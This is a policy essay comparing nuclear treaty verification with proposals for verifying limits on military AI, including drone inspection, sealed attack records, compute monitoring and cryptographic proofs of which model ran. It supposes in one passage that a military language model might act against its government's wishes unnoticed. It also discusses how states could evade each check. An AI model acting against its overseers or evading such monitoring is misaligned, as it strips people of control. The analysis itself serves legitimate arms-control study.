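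A company's terms of use are a weak form of arms control. Anthropic's restrictions did not keep Claude out of targeting, since it was part of the Maven system during the attack on Iran, in which officers approved the strikes. A company can monitor how a customer uses a model on the company's computers, but it needs the customer's agreement to monitor a copy on a closed military network. An army can also switch suppliers or download an open model. Most importantly, the terms bind one country's forces without requiring anything of its rivals. A treaty could change that by requiring every member to impose the same restrictions on its suppliers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to collect declarations from its chemical companies. It would still not cover models that armies train themselves.

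## How missile and nuclear treaties verified new weapons

Nuclear negotiators also had to limit things they couldn't observe directly. A satellite can't count the warheads inside a missile, and no government lets a rival's physicists take a warhead apart. American and Soviet negotiators therefore limited visible proxies for what worried them, and later invented measurements that revealed one fact about a weapon and little else.

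### Counting launchers

When talks on long-range missiles began in 1969, the Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The two sides therefore had to rely on national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, radar and other equipment that each state operates from outside the other's territory. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build and can't be moved, so in the interim agreement of 1972 the two sides promised not to start building new silos or other launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles.

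The number of launchers was a reasonable substitute for the number of warheads because the treaties were meant to prevent a surprise attack. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that a warhead in storage can't be used in such an attack. Negotiators also made satellite monitoring easier. Various treaties forbade jamming the satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets, and some required the owner to open a roof so that the missiles were visible from above.

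But a limit on launchers gives each side a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and both sides were already doing so. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore set a separate, lower limit on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If a country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the lower limit, whatever its missile actually carried. At two Soviet bases in Ukraine, single-warhead missiles stood in silos much like those of a type with several warheads, so their launchers counted towards the lower limit too. The United States never ratified SALT II, but each side said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did.

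START I, signed in 1991, counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads and limited each side to 6,000 in total. Each side could therefore estimate the other's warheads by counting missiles in satellite images, even though the warheads themselves were not visible. At ten warheads each, the Soviet Union's SS-18s accounted for about half of its limit, and the treaty required it to halve the number of these missiles. The official count could differ greatly from the real one, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead although it could carry a dozen or more bombs.

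New START (2010) counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an assigned number. The host country opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their details. The count was accurate on the day of the visit, but a missile carrying four warheads with room for ten could later take another six from storage.

Inspectors could visit only some of the bases, so both START treaties also required each side to declare where it kept its missiles. Baker notes that a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one, because a single visit can disprove a figure for one base but not a national total. Suppose a country has 50 bases and declares false figures for five of them. If inspectors visit ten bases at random, they have a 69 percent chance of reaching at least one of those five. A second year of visits raises the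 chance to about 90 percent. These odds assume that inspectors recognise a false figure and that the cheating takes place at declared bases.

### Telling missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s but could keep the SS-25, which had a longer range. The SS-25 was also a longer missile and had an extra stage, so Fujimoto and Benz go too far in calling the two "externally identical". However, their first stages looked alike, and the SS-25 travelled in a closed canister. American negotiators feared that the canister might conceal an SS-20, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter of an official history of the inspections.

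The SS-25 missile carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, which gave inspectors a way to tell them apart. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through a canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors recorded benchmark patterns during a special inspection in the summer of 1989. They could then hold a detector near a closed canister and compare its readings with the benchmarks, without learning much about the warhead's design. The detector was simple enough to be useful for other inspections, and Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used it under START and New START to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

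Measuring neutrons could not identify missiles at the factory, because they left it without warheads. American monitors were therefore stationed outside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet monitors outside a plant at Magna in Utah. Each team of about 30 people watched the fence and the exits but never went inside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate. At Votkinsk, missiles left by rail and passed through CargoScan, an American X-ray machine that could show whether the missile in the rail car was banned.

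The worst quarrel of the treaty's early years came in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed over whether CargoScan was ready and a missile left the plant during the dispute. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes this "Votkinsk missile crisis" as a rare low point. According to the history published by FAS, officials agreed on technical changes that met Soviet concerns, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

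Inspectors lost some of their access in a later dispute. When Russia began to build a successor to the SS-25, it let the new missile leave Votkinsk but refused the full set of inspection procedures. The two governments eventually replaced the right to image the contents of the canister with "selective imaging". NIPP (2026), an American think tank, calls this an amendment of the treaty without the Senate's consent. Its objection to the procedure is reasonable, but partial images could still reveal an SS-20 if they covered the right part of the canister, and Russia had an ordinary military reason to hide the rest of a new missile.

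The INF Treaty led to about 850 inspections, nearly all between 1988 and 2001, according to Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2024). The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The right to inspect ended in 2001, ten years after they destroyed the last missile, but the ban continued.

Russia then developed the 9M729, a cruise missile that, in the American view, broke the ban. Photographs could not settle the matter because only the missile's range made it illegal. According to The Moscow Times (2017), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thought that it was probably a longer-range version of a permitted missile, that it looked the same as the naval Kalibr, and that it used the same type of launcher as Russia's legal Iskander missiles. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from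 a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from fixed launchers for missiles not meant for use on land, so each test could pass as legal until someone showed that both involved the same missile. The treaty's commission never resolved the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Sharing test data

Counting warheads by missile type works only if each side can follow the other's tests. During a test, a missile radios measurements of its acceleration, fuel and steering to its makers, and a rival can pick up the signal. Analysts can use this telemetry to work out how many warheads the missile releases. If the last stage weighs 2,000 kilograms with its warheads and drops one weighing 200 kilograms, its acceleration under the same thrust rises by about 11 percent, which shows up in the measurements.

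A country can hide its missile test data by encrypting the signal, jamming foreign receivers, sending a narrow beam or recording everything in a capsule that falls to the ground. START I banned all of these practices, with 11 exceptions a year for encryption and capsules, and required each side to hand over its test data. A country could still supply false data, but the data would have to match what the other side's own radar and receivers had observed.

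Telemetry from test flights shows what a missile can do, but not what the missiles in silos carry. It mattered much less once New START inspectors could count warheads directly. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later said the treaty did not need telemetry. Baker reports that it stayed in the treaty partly because some senators remembered how useful it had been under START I.

New kinds of weapon can also fall outside rules written for older ones. New START covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc for most of their flight. Rakotoarimanga (2026) observes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that weapons that follow other paths for more than half their flight, such as hypersonic gliders, largely fell outside the treaty. Russia's Avangard glider was an exception because it sits on top of a long-range missile that the treaty did cover,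 and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Hypersonic missiles dropped from fighter aircraft were not subject to any such check.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead. They would need to if states agreed to dismantle warheads or limit the number in storage. Physicists have worked for decades on ways to convince the inspector that the warhead isn't a fake while assuring the host that the measurement doesn't reveal its design.

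One way to check that an object is a warhead is to measure a few attributes, such as whether it contains plutonium and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. Negotiators have to choose a permitted range wide enough to hide details of the design but narrow enough to exclude fakes made of other radioactive material. Alternatively, inspectors can pick a warhead at random from the host's declared stock, measure it, and use that measurement as a template for checking every later object. If the first warhead was a fake, the check will approve more fakes, so how inspectors choose it matters a great deal.

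The raw readings from a warhead contain secrets, so an *information barrier* processes them inside a closed box and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. The inspector then has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the box to show green. If the inspector built it, the host has to trust that it isn't secretly storing data. Both sides therefore want to examine the same device before anyone uses it near a warhead, and neither wants to leave the other alone with it afterwards.

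A *zero-knowledge* check avoids much of this by never recording the secret. The term comes from cryptography, where it means proving a statement without revealing anything else. In a design that Glaser published in 2014 with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves marks in detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with marks, choosing the number so that a genuine warhead would bring the count to an agreed total. The table shows an example for one detector with an agreed total of 1,000.

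| Object and preload | Marks loaded in advance | Marks added by the object | Total the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, honest preload | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake, honest preload | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Fake, preload altered to hide it | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead, altered preload | 600 | 300 | 900 |

If the warhead is genuine and the preload is honest, the inspector sees about 1,000 marks in every detector and can't work out the 300, which would reveal information about the design. Chance variation is about 32 marks either way (the square root of 1,000), so a total of 1,100 stands out, and using many detectors makes a fake even easier to spot.

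A host could cheat by preparing an honest set of detectors for the template and an altered set for the fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which object. Half the time, the altered set is behind the genuine warhead and both totals are wrong. A host who presented ten fakes, each with a fresh random choice, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

A Princeton team later tested the idea on steel and aluminium cubes, in conditions very different from those at a military storage site. Mayhew and colleagues consider zero-knowledge methods promising but complicated, and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to accept them. They describe warhead identification systems in general as "somewhat mature".

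Politics has held these devices back at least as much as physics. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed an attribute system with an information barrier for plutonium from weapons. The project ended when the governments lost interest, before questions about how to authenticate the equipment were settled. Between 2007 and 2015, Britain and Norway practised dismantling a warhead to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to make one. A UN group of experts is expected to start work on the subject in 2027.

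Some researchers propose postponing the hardest measurement, which is checking what is inside a warhead. Objects that the owner declares to be warheads would first be sealed and tracked from base to workshop to store. Armies would accept this more easily, and faking a system of bases and movements would take an enormous effort. The method would be weakest after deep reductions. Hiding 10 percent of 4,000 warheads would hardly change the military balance, but one or two hidden warheads could matter a great deal if a country's rivals had given up all of theirs.

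### What inspectors caught and missed

Baker reviewed the public record of three groups of nuclear agreements: those meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian weapons, and those banning tests. In each group, he found no known major failure of the strongest verification system that states had widely put into practice, though weaker earlier systems did fail.

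The most serious failures involved secret sites. Under the original agreements with countries that had renounced nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors mainly checked nuclear material at sites the country had declared. No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity from a declared site. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built undeclared sites, and the inspectors did not detect them. Iraq came close to building a bomb and did secret work in buildings next to those the IAEA visited. The world learned of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

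The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors much wider access, but they still depend on outside help to know where to look. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had special powers after the war.

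The American-Russian agreements with extensive inspections led to only one accusation of serious secret cheating, over Russia's 9M729 missile. The United States made the accusation about five years after development began, by Baker's account, and Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's intermediate-range force before the INF Treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. It gave adequate warning, but the treaty still ended.

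A perfect detection record is weak evidence that a verification system works when few countries have tried to cheat. If a system caught three attempts out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent under the rule used earlier for munitions trials with no failures. The record also omits any cheating that went undetected. The evidence is somewhat better for test bans, because the network of about 300 stations that monitors for nuclear explosions detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

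These verification systems took decades to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and at first checked only research reactors. It extended its checks to all declared facilities during the 1960s and early 1970s, and to undeclared ones in the 1990s. The superpowers relied on satellites alone in 1972, then accepted inspections for medium-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones in 1991. Baker sees an advantage in starting with a limited system, because governments accept intrusive methods more easily once they have seen milder ones work. But an existing system can be hard to change. The Additional Protocol needed each country's separate agreement, and 25 years later many still had not joined.

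The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, or about $50,000 per activity. That is a small sum for a government but a real burden for an inspected site that has to stop work. Cost was the main reason the United States and Russia let START I expire in 2009 and negotiated simpler inspections for New START, which also dropped monitoring at factory gates.

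### When rivals accept inspection

Most arms control agreements have no verification like this. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to examine 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. They sorted the agreements by the strongest form of oversight each provides. The strongest form is an independent body that can check compliance, followed by states reporting on themselves, and then by states consulting each other when a concern comes up. Almost 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight.

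States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The second figure depends on what counts as new verification. It apparently excludes a 2006 treaty among five Central Asian states that keeps nuclear weapons out of their region and relies on IAEA inspectors. The drop would still be large if that treaty were included. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, in a treaty that had no verification rules of its own.

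Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, but the history shows the vulnerability more clearly than the trust. Moscow and Washington put monitors outside each other's missile factories because they did not trust each other's word, much as Schelling would have expected. But both wanted the limit itself. To get rid of the other's medium-range missiles, each was willing to give up its own and let foreign monitors live at its factory gate. When that desire faded, as in the Trilateral Initiative, good equipment was not enough to keep the project going.

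Negotiators who wanted a limit also needed something suitable to count. Silos stay in place, missiles are large and come from a few factories, and plutonium and highly enriched uranium are rare, hard to make and radioactive. Negotiators also restricted their limits to what they could measure. In the early 1960s they could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need, so the 1963 treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from far away. They did not agree on a treaty that banned underground tests as well until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

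Experts from both sides can also repeat neutron counts, X-ray images and seismic measurements and agree on what the results mean. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and its end left the two largest arsenals without agreed caps for the first time in more than half a century, as Keaten (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Verification had already stopped. Both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

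No agreement has replaced New START. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that Washington had not accepted Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

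Satellites can still count silos and submarines in port, but the treaty no longer bars either side from hiding its missiles from them, and inspectors may not look under a missile's nose cone to count its warheads. Each government therefore has to estimate how many stored warheads its rival has put back on missiles, and a cautious planner will assume a high number.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other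 two countries' arsenals, but in his remarks at the summit President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Donald Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would want the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up.

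## Proposals for verifying limits on military AI

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at a US national laboratory, point out that inspectors have no measurement for military AI comparable to the neutron counts used in nuclear arms control, and that no method can yet show in advance that a model will behave dangerously. They add that an agreement could fail even if both governments meant to keep it, because a language model that helps run a country's forces might act against its own government's wishes without anyone noticing in time.

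Verification of military AI is being held to a higher standard than nuclear inspectors ever met. Inspectors used detectors to identify the missile in a canister, and nobody expected them to determine whether Moscow would fire it. Their measurements were useful because a state would have struggled to deploy banned missiles without affecting them. For military AI, researchers have proposed checking the connections inside a weapon, keeping a sealed record of each attack, monitoring the use of computing power, and providing mathematical evidence of which model ran. The value of each proposal depends on how easily a state could break the rule without affecting what is measured.

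### Inspecting the machine

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how inspectors could determine whether a weapon contains AI and what that AI can command. Armies are unlikely to let inspectors read all of a drone's software, and inspectors would learn little from reading a trained network anyway. Mittelsteadt starts from the fact that a drone's many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release, often have their own software. Inspectors therefore need to see only the subsystems that matter to the treaty.

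Under one proposal, a drone's owner would open some subsystems to inspectors as "verification zones" and keep the rest closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. If the rule were that a human must order every attack, the weapon release system would be open, while the operating system and fuel management could stay closed. Inspectors would then trace every path by which a command can reach the weapon. The drone would pass if every path led back to a human operator, and fail if any path started in a closed zone, because AI could be sending the command.

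Many existing drones would fail inspection because their parts are so closely connected. Designers could leave out the wiring between the AI and the weapon, or add a checkpoint, a short program that every command to the weapon must pass through. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from an AI navigation system but accept an order to fire only from the operator. The checkpoint is the most useful idea in the paper because an inspector can read a short program and see what the network is able to control, even though nobody can reliably predict what a trained network will do. But armies would have to redesign their weapons, accept some delay in passing commands, and show a rival part of a system that the rival's hackers would like to attack.

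Inspectors could check hardware instead of software by looking for AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations at once. If the weapon release system has no such chip and no connection to a subsystem with one, AI probably doesn't control it. But Mittelsteadt concedes that an ordinary processor can also run AI, only more slowly, and that the slower speed may be enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip doesn't prove that AI controls weapon release either, since a drone may need one to navigate.

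The owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt's main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Inspectors could store the hash of the approved software and compute it again on their next visit. An army that updates its drones every week would keep failing this comparison, so it makes sense to hash only the checkpoint, which should rarely change.

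A matching hash confirms only that the approved version was installed on the day of the visit, because the owner could reinstall it just before the inspectors arrive. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests putting a device in the drone that regularly computes and broadcasts the hash, or a sensor that detects unfamiliar patterns in the processor's faint electromagnetic emissions. In research funded by the Pentagon, a method similar to the sensor detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Both devices were theoretical when he wrote. In a war, broadcasting would also reveal the drone's position. Wear, power lines and radar jamming can alter the emissions, and if this caused a false alarm on 1 percent of flights, an army flying 10,000 missions a day would have 100 false alarms daily.

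The easiest way to cheat may be to replace the drone's human operator with software on the ground, which could give orders to fire at machine speed. A checkpoint can confirm that an order came from the operator's console, but not that a person gave it. This method would still need a working radio link, so it would lose one of the main advantages of autonomy, but inspectors who looked only at the drone would miss the violation.

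### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considers it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. It proposes checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it. The army would keep a detailed record of the attack and give an international organisation only a hash of that record. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) develops the scheme further.

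Suppose a drone from country A destroys a lorry in country B and kills four aid workers. B alleges that the drone chose the lorry by itself, and A replies that an operator gave the order. Under the scheme, the evidence would build up as follows.

1. At 09:41:05 the operator marks the lorry on the screen, and at 09:41:12 orders the attack. The console records the video and data the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
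2. A device on the console stores a hash of this record with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone.
3. The drone fires at 09:41:14. A second glass box on the drone stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. The console then sends its hash to the drone's box, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes on a routine visit a few weeks later.
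5. Five months after the strike, when the details no longer affect the fighting, the organisation asks A for the full record and computes the hash again.

If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the inspectors collected its hash, and they can use the record to check whether the order came before the shot. This would settle some cases that examining a wreck cannot, including the earlier one of the drone that followed a moving truck. The organisation learns nothing about A's tactics from the hashes of A's other attacks, although the times reveal when and how often A attacked.

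A might say that the record is missing. B's artillery could have destroyed the console, or jamming could have cut the link before the drone received the hash, but A could also have cheated by using an unregistered drone with no glass box. A single missing record isn't enough to tell which happened, but a large number would point to cheating. If honest units lose 2 percent of their records, an army that carries out 1,000 attacks should be missing about 20, and 200 would be very hard to explain. The treaty would have to make each army responsible for keeping its records, or losing them would become the standard way to cheat.

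Weapons that explode on impact are harder to verify because the explosion also destroys their glass box. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the console just before the attack. Heavy jamming could block the transmission, so even an honest army would have the most gaps in its records on the battlefields where its rival has most reason to suspect autonomous attacks.

A could also stage the record by letting the drone choose its own targets while the console produces a film of a hand pressing a button. The hash would not expose this, because it shows only that nobody changed the record later. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult. The time stamps help, because the fake would have to exist before the shot and agree with the drone's own data and with anything B filmed from the ground. But software that generates video has made such a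 fake much easier to produce than it was in 2013, so investigators would also want to question the operators and see their duty rosters.

Events on the battlefield can also expose a staged log. Altmann suggests watching for reactions too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If a swarm makes 200 attacks in ten minutes and a person needs 30 seconds for each decision, the army needs at least ten operators, so a log that names only three would be suspicious.

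The organisation could also open records at random. If 5 percent of a large number of attacks had staged records, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If inspectors recognised only half of the staged records in the sample, their chance of catching at least one would be 78 percent. Attacks by unregistered drones would not be in the sample.

The easiest way for a state to evade the rule would be to have a real operator approve every target the software suggests after a one-second glance. The record would be genuine. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring the commander to have enough information to identify the target without relying on a machine's assessment. Armies that buy target-recognition software are unlikely to agree to that requirement. The record would at least show how long the operator looked, so a treaty could set a minimum time.

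Altmann expects the scheme to cost little, because armed forces already record their remote attacks and hashing software is in everyday use. In 2024 he wrote that the glass boxes still had to be built and tested, and that ways to cheat still had to be studied. Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the risk of later discovery should be enough to deter cheating if states combined it with inspections and intelligence. This is plausible for a government that expects to live with its neighbours after the war, but one that fears losing has less reason to worry about an inquiry five months later.

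### Monitoring computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so it is much harder to hide than a change to a drone's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states could verify rules on computing on this scale, including limits on military models. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matches the owner's description and rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The proposal has six layers of checks, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail.

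| Layer | How it works | What a cheat would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | Tamper with the chips or their design |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Disguise the data or bypass the taps |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total use from signs such as power consumption | Keep hidden work within the margin of error |
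| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Rely on a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Use staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Keep the project secret from foreign spies |

The sensors provide a check on the computing jobs that a data centre's owner declares. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the owner declares jobs that used 6.5 million, but the power meters indicate that every chip was busy all month. The undeclared 700,000 chip-hours would be enough to run almost 1,000 chips all month on other work. The method depends on accurate estimates, because if the meters have a 5 percent margin of error, the owner could hide the work of 500 chips.

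An owner could also misdescribe the declared work. To catch this, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Rounding differences between chips have made this difficult, because the results may differ slightly even when the owner has been honest. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made progress on this problem by using software to predict the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip.

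Even a perfect audit would show only which code and data went into a model, not what its owner will use it for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which technical rules would achieve a political aim is a separate problem.

Their proposal leaves out smaller activities to avoid intruding on them, but small drones run on small models. A project that uses 2,000 chips for three months takes about 4.3 million chip-hours. The engineers in the earlier example, who retrained a farm drone's vision model in a day, might have used eight chips, or 192 chip-hours. To detect that retraining, inspectors would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 20,000 and watch any university department or small company with a few chips. The finished model would then run on a chip in the drone, where no monitor in a data centre could detect it.

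These proposals only partly cover decision-support systems. Inspectors might learn that a country is training a large model, but an army can copy the finished model to its headquarters and run it on far fewer chips than training required. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) ran a language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a single graphics card.

Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power only in military AI, which would spare civilian research. They suggest that computing power may be more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. This may be true of models that plan campaigns, but is unlikely to be true of drones, whose danger depends more on the warhead and the number built. An army could also train its models in a civilian data centre, so inspectors who visited only military data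 centres would miss those models.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. The technical layers are less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until much more research is done.

### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. The owner first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, which commits the owner to that version. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. As in the zero-knowledge check of a warhead, the inspector learns very little beyond the fact that the claim is true.

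A calculation can be checked without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a computer returns table C as the product of tables A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take a trillion multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 300 million. If C contains an error, the two results will almost certainly differ, because r is picked after C is produced. Proof systems apply random tests of this general kind to every step of the model, and zero-knowledge proof systems also hide the numbers being tested.

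Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one output of a 13-billion-parameter model from an input of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) called speed the biggest difficulty with such proofs. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

| System | Model size | Tokens | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
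| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 | 59 seconds alone, about 9 seconds each in batches |

Solberg puts the cost of the Sable proof at 6.4 cents. Producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic's FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times the normal chip time. An earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours. The 59-second figure comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing method.

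Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an inspector can do it at home, on a computer that the inspected army has never touched. Warhead inspectors never had this advantage. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions verifying limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use of such proofs.

The two systems have different weaknesses. Sable does not hide the model completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download. FlashProve hides the model, but by default each proof covers only the next token. Even when it checks a whole reply, a shortened reply still passes, so a recommendation to bomb a building could pass after someone cut a warning about the hospital next door from the end.

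Both systems also generate proofs only for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original in 86 percent of positions. An army that wanted proofs would have to use the whole-number version, and its lawyers would have to test it.

A larger gap is that proofs cover only the answers an army chooses to prove. It could prove that the approved model ran in the morning and use another in the afternoon. Monitoring computing power would help only if it accounted for every chip in the headquarters. Adding the proof to the sealed record of each attack might be easier, so that any strike based on an AI recommendation also needs evidence of which model made it. At Sable's price, proofs for 1,000 targets would cost about $64. The army would keep the secret question and answer until investigators opened the record. If the record also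 noted where each target came from, investigators could settle a dispute like the one over whether the Maven system identified the school in Minab.

Proof that the approved model ran lets an auditor confirm that the model in use is the one outside experts evaluated. This makes the earlier tests more useful, though it does not show that the model is safe. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifying AI, considered this check achievable with current methods.

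### How much proof a limit needs

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that it is time for formal limits on military AI. They compare AI with biology, where companies as well as governments do the research, laboratories around the world have the skills, and most of the work has peaceful uses. They think these conditions are why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and they expect military AI to be even harder to inspect because software is intangible and changes quickly. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which states explain what they are doing without accepting limits.

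Some limits have also survived with little or no verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although nobody inspects for compliance. But secretly breaking one of these bans would be unlikely to win a war. The Soviet Union expected far more from its biological weapons, which went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, attribute this partly to relying too much on what states reported about themselves.

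Paul Nitze, who had proposed the test for missile defences, said that verification must let a state detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit (quoted in Mittelsteadt). How much proof a limit needs therefore depends on what a state could gain by cheating secretly.

By this standard, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch needs comparatively little proof. An automatic launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government gains little deterrence by breaking the promise in secret. It might still do so to guarantee retaliation, and an accident would be catastrophic, but the rival would not lose a war by trusting the promise. A ban on autonomous drones needs much more proof, because in a heavily jammed war the side that secretly kept them might win the opening battles, and a sealed record opened five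 months later would come too late to prevent this.

Limits on deployment can avoid the software problem by covering autonomous and remotely controlled weapons alike. States might agree, for example, to keep all armed drones and uncrewed boats at least 100 kilometres from one another's missile submarine bases. Altmann notes that an aircraft's ability to carry weapons is visible from the outside, in features such as bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. About 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up, but they might keep them out of a particular area. Satellites, patrols and visiting inspectors could then look for vehicles inside the prohibited area. Such a rule would make a surprise attack harder to prepare, but would not keep autonomous weapons out of a war once it had begun.

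| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | AI in nuclear command and warning | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the machine | Best for large weapons with a separate firing system; weak for small drones | Of little use, since the software fires nothing | Could show that only people can order a launch, if the owner admitted inspectors | Concept; requires redesigned weapons |
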